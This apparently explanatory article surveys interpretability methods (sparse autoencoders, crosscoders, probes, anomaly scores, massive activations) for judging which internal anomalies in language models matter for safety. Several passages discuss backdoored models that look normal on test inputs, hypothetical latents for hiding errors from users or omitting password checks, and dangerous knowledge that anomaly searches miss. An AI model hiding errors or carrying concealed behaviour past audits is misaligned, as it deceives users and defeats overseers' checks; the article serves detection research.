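# Judging which internal anomalies in neural networks matter for safety

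## What an internal anomaly is and when it matters

An internal anomaly is a part or state of a neural network that departs from a stated reference, such as the network's state on typical inputs, its other components, or another network. It may be a single number, a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, or a group of components that work together. Researchers studying the internals of language models often find anomalies, such as values thousands of times larger than their neighbors, components they give labels like "deception", and structures that appear during a round of training. Most are harmless, but a few may be the first visible sign that a model will write sabotaged code or help someone build a weapon.

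Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, supplies the tools for finding anomalies. It matters to safety researchers because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, good results on a finite set of prompts do not establish which internal mechanism produced them. But researchers who look inside a network find many strange things, and they must then decide which ones deserve concern.

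### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. In the phrase "the river bank", for example, it can carry information from "river" to the position of "bank", which helps distinguish the riverside meaning from the financial one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and often retrieves facts. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

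Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the vector at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $k$, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

This leaves out some rescaling between layers. The sum lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from single components and study them one at a time.

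Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. An odd weight is always there to find, but an odd activation appears only when an input produces it, and such inputs may be rare.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A single activation seldom means much on its own, because the same neuron (one unit of an MLP) often responds to several unrelated subjects. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers therefore work with features, which are properties that the model represents internally. They often model a feature as a direction in activation space, though Barez and colleagues list cases in which a direction describes the representation badly.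 A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a computation. In the best-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to find features when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ by

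$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that latent is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalizes the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and also penalizes total activity, which pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures.

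The rewriting is only approximate, since the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The labels are also approximate, because people or other language models initially guess them from the texts on which each latent is most active.

With a probe, the researcher chooses the property first. For example, to build a probe for whether a statement is true, researchers collect true and false statements and train a simple classifier to distinguish them using only the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

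To learn whether a component does anything, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove the component or fix it at a neutral value and see what changes. In steering, they add or subtract a direction in the activations while the model runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers moved from asking whether a model encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behavior, to what exact algorithm links input and output.

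Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what one has that the other lacks. The two are often the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data.

### Unusual compared with what

The simplest measure of strangeness is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average of a reference set:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

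Here $x$ is the value, $\mu$ is the average of the reference set and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A common rule of thumb flags any score above 3 or below −3. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one in 370 observations is that extreme, according to the teaching site Statistics By Jim. The site also warns that the method may be inaccurate for data that aren't normally distributed. Activations aren't normally distributed, since a handful of them are enormous.

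*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an activation of 2,622 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta. A mid-sized activation in the same layer averaged 0.2 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Measured against that reference, the large activation has a z-score of (2,622 − 0.2) / 0.3, or roughly 8,700, which is far above any reasonable threshold for an anomaly.

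The z-score can also be calculated using the values that the large activation itself had on those 100 texts as the reference. They averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, so the z-score is (2,622 − 2,556.8) / 141.0, or 0.46, which makes 2,622 ordinary by this measure. A value of 0.2, unremarkable almost anywhere else in the layer, would be strange in that spot, with a z-score of about −18. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found similar stability across inputs and tasks in a newer model.

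Both calculations are correct. The first shows that LLaMA2-7B contains an unusual component, while the second shows that nothing unusual happened on this text. The reference can also be another model. A direction that makes a chat assistant refuse dangerous requests may be anomalous compared with the base model it was trained from, but common among other assistants. A report of an anomaly is therefore incomplete unless it states the reference.

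For whole vectors the counterpart of the z-score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. With a single entry it reduces to the size of $z$. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied it to models with a deliberate quirk: they made systematic errors when the name "Bob" was in the prompt and answered normally for "Alice". The reference set held only Alice's easy questions, since in practice people may be able to vouch only for easy cases. The detector then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Alice's hard questions differed from the reference as well, and nothing was wrong with them.

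This kind of work is called mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) define "normal" using a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. Their detector flags an output when the trusted examples explain it poorly. A flag is a reason to examine the output further, but it doesn't indicate how bad the output is.

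### Strangeness and harm

How much harm a component could do depends on what it causes the model to do, in which situations, and to whom. This can't be calculated from how strange the component is, meaning how far it is from a reference.

Computer security also ran into the confusion between abnormal and harmful. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed that break-ins would show up as abnormal use of a computer, and a generation of intrusion detectors used this idea. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) objected that on modern networks many malicious events look normal and many unusual ones are innocent. They added that what counts as malicious depends on the site. For example, a military network may forbid file-sharing that a university considers normal. Harm from a language model also depends on its setting, since detailed knowledge of explosives is useful in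 an assistant for mining engineers but a risk in a homework helper.

Suppose that auditors examine a coding assistant before its release. They find a latent that reaches huge values on the text of a single obsolete software license and is inactive on all other text. It is very strange but harmless, because it only helps the model quote the license. They also find an attention head that matches closing brackets to opening ones, which is neither strange nor harmful. Finally, they find a direction that the previous version lacked, and whenever it is active, the assistant leaves the password check out of login code. This direction is both strange and dangerous, and finding it justifies the search for anomalies.

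The same assistant might contain neurons that hold working instructions for making a nerve agent. Their activations are average in size and mixed in with those for ordinary chemistry. The assistant's previous version had them too, as do comparable models trained on similar text. The neurons look normal against each of these references, so by definition they are not an internal anomaly, and a search for anomalies will miss them.

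A dangerous model can also look normal because none of the test inputs trigger its dangerous behavior. Keenan and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger, processes harmless inputs normally. An audit that finds no anomalies is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Alarming labels can also mislead. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into their mere existence. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a model would need some representation of deceit even for harmless tasks such as summarizing *Othello*.

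### Four verdicts

An investigation of an apparent anomaly can end in one of four verdicts:

- An artifact is an apparent anomaly that comes from the measuring tool and not from the model. A latent may seem to exist only in a newly trained model, for example, because of the way researchers trained the dictionary.
- A cosmetic anomaly is real but contributes to no harmful behavior in any situation the model could plausibly meet. Ordinary performance may still depend on it.
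- A safety-critical anomaly causes, enables or reliably signals behavior that could do serious harm. A mere signal counts because a warning can be useful without being a cause, as with smoke.
- An anomaly is unresolved while the evidence does not support any of the other verdicts.

Inspectors of metal parts and other materials sort their findings in a similar way. ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Nondestructive Examinations* (2022) divides what an instrument picks up into false, nonrelevant and relevant indications, and a later edition (ASTM, 2026) keeps this division. A relevant indication requires evaluation, so it is closer to "unresolved" than to "safety-critical". A flaw counts as a defect only if it fails stated acceptance criteria.

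Deleting a cosmetic anomaly can still damage a model. The activation of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B is one of four very large ones. When Sun and colleagues set all four to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they fixed the four at their usual averages instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these values even though they carry almost no information about the text, and nothing in the experiment links them to harmful behavior. Because features share dimensions (superposition), removing a harmless one can also damage others, possibly including those that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

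A verdict also holds only for the situations that the investigators considered. Ablation and steering test whether a component matters "on a specified distribution" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), meaning a particular range of inputs. A latent with no effect in English conversation might matter when the model reads email in Korean or runs commands on a server. This makes "cosmetic" harder to establish than "safety-critical", which needs only one solid demonstration of serious harm in a plausible situation. A "cosmetic" verdict applies to every situation the model could plausibly meet, and no test set covers them all, so it always rests partly on extrapolation. Either verdict may need to be reviewed if the model is trained further or given new tools.

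Investigators first have to rule out the measuring tool as the source of an anomaly, because there is no point in measuring the effects of something that is not there. Well-studied oddities such as extreme activations give them some practice in recognizing what is real. Next they need experiments to find out whether the anomaly changes behavior. When a comparison of two models yields thousands of candidates, they also need a way to choose the few worth testing. They then have to find the range of situations in which the anomaly becomes active, including those an adversary could create. With those answers they can interpret an alarming finding in a deployed model, estimate how many false alarms and misses to expect, and weigh the consequences of each. The last question is how severe the anomaly is, and methods that engineers, doctors and software security teams have used for decades to make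 similar judgments can help answer it.

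## Ruling out artifacts of the measuring tool

A latent is part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the model under study may contain nothing that corresponds to it. When a latent looks strange, researchers first have to check whether the SAE's training caused this. But they can also wrongly dismiss a real property of the model as an artifact of the SAE.

### How sparse autoencoders create oddities

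Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective of an SAE, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between an activation vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of latent activity. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents at each token. BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch of text, so some tokens get more latents than others.

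Neither term depends on how the model uses its activations, so a dictionary can do well on both without matching the model's features. Some latents end up dead, meaning they are never active on the training text. A dead latent adds nothing to $\hat{x}$, so training does little to correct it. Its presence is therefore not evidence that the model has an unused feature. A dictionary may also contain duplicates, which are latents with nearly the same direction, or split one feature into several narrower latents. For example, a feature for legal language might become one latent for contracts and another for court rulings.

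Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular directions $s$ and $w$, each of length 1, and its activation at "short" is $s + w$. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, the penalty applies to 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity. A single latent along $s + w$ gives the same reconstruction with only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 units. Training therefore favors a "short" latent that absorbs the first-letter information, and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". The penalty created this gap, even though it looks like an anomaly in the model. Similarly, a latent labeled "deception" could be inactive on some kinds of deceptive text.

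*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting and absorption among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries, along with the error term $x - \hat{x}$, the part of each activation that no latent describes.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs find features when the right answer is known. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200, and trained four kinds of SAE with the same number of latents as features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real model,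 so the exact percentages may not carry over. Still, the bias toward common features matters for safety, because SAEs are most likely to miss features like those behind rare dangerous behaviors.

### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, since probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation.

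A network that has learned nothing is one such alternative. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia suite, choosing models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared several versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
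- the trained model after they had replaced its weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, once with the embeddings (the vectors looked up for each token) and once without
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, explanations of latents from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained version. Only the noise control fell to near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, so the test becomes less able to distinguish random from trained versions as models grow.

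Random networks give readable latents partly because text has structure of its own. Each token has the same starting vector every time it appears, and random layers can preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find a latent for, say, the word "bomb". Such a latent accurately reflects the input but is no evidence of anything the model learned. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

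$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too, but low entropy on an alarming latent suggests that it may only detect a word.

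Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse control, with a trained model and a partly random SAE. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and repeated the work on Llama 3 8B. In one version of the SAE they fixed every latent's direction at a random value. In another they fixed at random the encoder weights, which determine the texts that activate each latent. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

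The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and descriptions of their latents predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90%. They did as well or better at editing facts, a test in which researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The versions with fully random parts explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and were clearly worse at editing facts. On one test, though, the SAE with random directions matched the trained one at 70% accuracy. The task was to find the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a profession or a positive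 review. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some fit almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores and do not conclude that SAEs are useless. If someone finds a latent labeled "plans to deceive", a clear label and a high score are weak evidence until a random control has failed to produce a label as clear and a score as high.

### Latents that seem to exist in only one model

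A crosscoder is a dictionary for two models at once, and researchers use it for model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that compare a base model with the chat model made from it. For each text, the crosscoder computes one activity $f_j$ per latent, and uses it to rewrite both models' activations, with a separate direction for each model:

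$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, latent $j$ plays no part in rewriting the base model, and it is natural to conclude that chat training created the feature. Earlier work had drawn this conclusion from a score that compares the two lengths:

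$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

Equal lengths give 0.5, and a base direction of zero gives 1. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. They show that with an L1 penalty, a latent can reach that score even though the base model has the feature too. The penalty is

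$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right),$$

and it goes wrong in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the weaker of the two directions to zero. Take a simplified case with a single latent whose activity is always 1. If the best reconstruction of a model requires a direction of length $a$, training picks the length $m$ that minimizes $(a - m)^2 + \lambda m$, which is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose $a$ is 1.0 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The chat direction shrinks to 0.7 and the base direction to exactly zero. With the true lengths, the latent would have scored 0.85, below the cutoff for "chat-only", but it now scores 1, the maximum. The part of the base model's activity that the latent should have explained ends up in the error term.

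In latent decoupling, the crosscoder captures the feature in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose a feature has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. A shared latent with an activity of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activity of 1, also add 2 in total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

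To detect both problems they devised Latent Scaling, which returns to the activations themselves. For each chat-only latent they calculate the multiple of it that best fits the base model:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. To find out why a latent wrongly appears chat-only, they split each model's activations into the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, and calculate a ratio for each part. If the latent fits the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it fits the reconstruction, the cause is decoupling, meaning other latents represent the feature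 in the base model. They count a latent as chat-specific when the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, and most of those passed. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, so nothing pushes a weak one to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and training favors shared latents because each takes up one place, while a decoupled pair takes up two.

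The difference also shows up in behavior. Minder and colleagues added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced this distance by 50% near the start of a response, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high $\Delta_j$ did no better than the rest, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling identified useful ones. The experiments covered only the middle layers of small models. Even a latent that passes these tests may represent an old feature that the chat model uses in new situations, because a crosscoder can't distinguish that from a new feature.

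### Real features that look like noise

SAE latents should rarely be active, but some, called dense latents, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these were a by-product of training, and some added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had some if the training procedure produced them by itself. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and the new SAE had dense latents as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and training an SAE for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents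 either.

Some properties of the dense latents are still artifacts of the SAE. Most of the latents active on over 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover a quantity that varies both ways along a line. The SAE therefore splits one line in the model into two latents that are never active together. An analyst who counted them as two independent features would mistake the split for a property of the model.

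Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified what some dense latents do. Some track how far the text is into a sentence or paragraph, which the model needs to predict a period. Others raise the probability of all next tokens that start with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it changes that uncertainty. Certain pairs in the middle layers appear to change meaning from text to text. One of these distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another, so a label based on either document would be wrong for the other.

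"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" explains fewer than half of the dense latents, and suggests that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. The retraining test shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, but it doesn't show what any particular latent does. A researcher who filters out all dense latents as noise could therefore throw away a real anomaly.

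### Neurons or learned dictionaries

Researchers adopted learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped publish some of the original examples, now blames the messy neurons of early image models on design flaws and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design of one such model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

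Cammarata roughly estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix several jobs turn out to have grown from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

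If this is right, an anomaly that appears only through a dictionary deserves more suspicion. A latent may still describe a real combination of neurons, but researchers should then be able to find those neurons and examine them without the dictionary. This applies most directly to MLPs, which contain the neurons. Many SAEs and crosscoders read the residual stream, which also includes the output of attention, and a feature that attention writes there may have no corresponding neuron.

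The most direct evidence comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The paper examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents whose read and write directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents made up about half of all latent activity. The other latents poorly predicted how small changes to the MLP's input affect its output, and they varied more between training runs.

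Their figures on repeated training are less one-sided than their summary, which says that only latents that match neurons recur. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. More than half of the recurring latents in the large dictionary therefore represented something stable that no single neuron captured. Transcoders were also far better than neurons at detecting very specific features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects a given two-word phrase, the transcoder's best candidate responded most strongly to that phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A dictionary may reveal a narrow anomaly, such as a response to an unusual phrase, that no neuron shows clearly.

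Other work supports the claim that neurons are useful units. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit about as compact as one built from SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The paper acknowledges that some neurons do have unrelated jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled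 cases. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both on a question about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, so it looks like a mixture only if judged by the questions that activate it.

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An auditor of a large model therefore has more neurons to read, even if each one is readable. Inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already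 sorted the tokens, but did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises an objection more relevant to anomalies. Neurons that are readable on ordinary text may not be readable on gibberish, on the malformed tokens that make models behave erratically, or on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Dangerous anomalies may appear on these inputs. Until someone tests neurons on them, there is no good reason to give up dictionaries and rely on neurons alone.

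### Checks to run on an apparent anomaly

Suppose auditors compare a new version of a coding assistant with the old one. Using an L1 crosscoder, they find a latent that seems to exist only in the new version, and a language model labels it "hiding errors from the user". The auditors can run four checks before they treat the latent as real.

The auditors can retrain the crosscoder with a different random seed and look for a latent with nearly the same direction that is active on the same texts. If they find one, the original latent is unlikely to be an accident of training. It could still result from shrinkage or decoupling, which come from the penalty and can recur with every seed. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained. In a large dictionary, failing to find a match is weak evidence that the latent was an accident, since only about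 2% of the latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's million-entry dictionary recurred.

An anomaly is less likely to be an artifact if a different kind of tool also finds it. A BatchTopK crosscoder removes the L1 penalty. A probe trained on examples of hidden and reported errors doesn't use a dictionary, and neither does a neuron-by-neuron comparison of the two versions of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the tools have different weaknesses, because two L1 crosscoders may agree due to a shared flaw.

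The auditors can randomize the assistant's weights, train the same kind of dictionary on the result and label its latents in the same way. If a latent there is also labeled "hiding errors", the label probably reflects words in the text. To test the claim that the latent is exclusive to the new version, it is better to run the crosscoder on two identical copies of the old version. Any latent that seems to belong to only one copy must be an artifact.

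The auditors can check a latent against the raw activations by measuring how much both versions' activations vary along the latent's direction on the same texts, or by applying Latent Scaling. If the old version's activations vary just as much as the new version's, the latent isn't exclusive to the new version. If they vary only a little, the result is harder to interpret, because features share dimensions and an unrelated feature may point partly the same way. Raw activations are also a useful check on natural language autoencoders, whose written descriptions of activations can be wrong.

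Raw activations also contain what the dictionary left out. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the crosscoder's error term accounted for at least as much of the chat model's change in behavior as its latents did. Auditors who look only at latents could therefore find every one harmless and still miss a dangerous change.

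## Extreme activations and under-trained tokens

Some anomalies, such as enormous activations and the vectors of tokens that a model hardly saw in training, are visible in the raw numbers. Researchers don't need a learned dictionary to find them, so there is little doubt that they are real. The open questions are what they do and whether they matter for safety.

### Massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks

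A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream. By the loose definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues, its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. Their 2024 study found very few of them in the models of the time. When LLaMA2-7B read a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer qualified. They always appeared in the same dimensions, and at predictable tokens:

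| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

An outlier feature is a whole dimension of the residual stream with large values at many tokens. Under the usual definition, its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on nearly every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations. Outlier features and massive activations can overlap in newer models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*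 that dimension 1423 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others.

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. It is a matter of attention weights and not of values in the residual stream. An attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the vector at each position. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, or to itself, is

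$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The weights always add up to 1, so a head can't simply ignore everything when it finds nothing relevant. But if it puts 90% of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it comes close to doing so.

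The first token is usually the attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks there even when the input was a random sequence of tokens, and showed that the first token has an unusually small value vector. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks appeared.

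Attention sinks and massive activations tend to occur together. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 on, most attention goes to the two tokens that have them.

### A constant and not a message

As noted earlier, zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B sharply lowers its accuracy, but fixing them at their average values does not. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same in LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations. Zeroing both cut average accuracy from 71.94% to 37.50% and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.88 to 5,729 on Wikipedia articles. Fixing both at their averages left accuracy at 71.92% and perplexity at 4.88. As a control, they zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance did not drop.

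An activation can carry information about the text only if it varies from one text to the next. Fixing it at its average removes that variation and keeps only its typical size. The models performed as well as before, so they rely on the size and make little or no use of the variation. The activation works like the constant $b$ in $y = wx + b$, which is the same for every $x$ but can't be left out. Zeroing alone could not have shown this, because it removes both the constant and any information about the text. Any ablation can also do damage by putting a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

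The evidence covers only ordinary text and standard tests, so it can't exclude a change on some rare input.

### How a spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these activations from beginning to end in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* and found that one or two early MLPs create them. They come from the layer 2 MLP in Llama 2 7B and the layer 7 MLP in Qwen3 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also attributes them to layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3-4B, mainly to its MLP and partly to the normalization step before it.

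The MLPs in these models take two linear readings of their input $h$, pass one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two together. For tokens that spike, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so the output is close to a product of two linear readings and grows with the square of the input. In an affected dimension $k$ it is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

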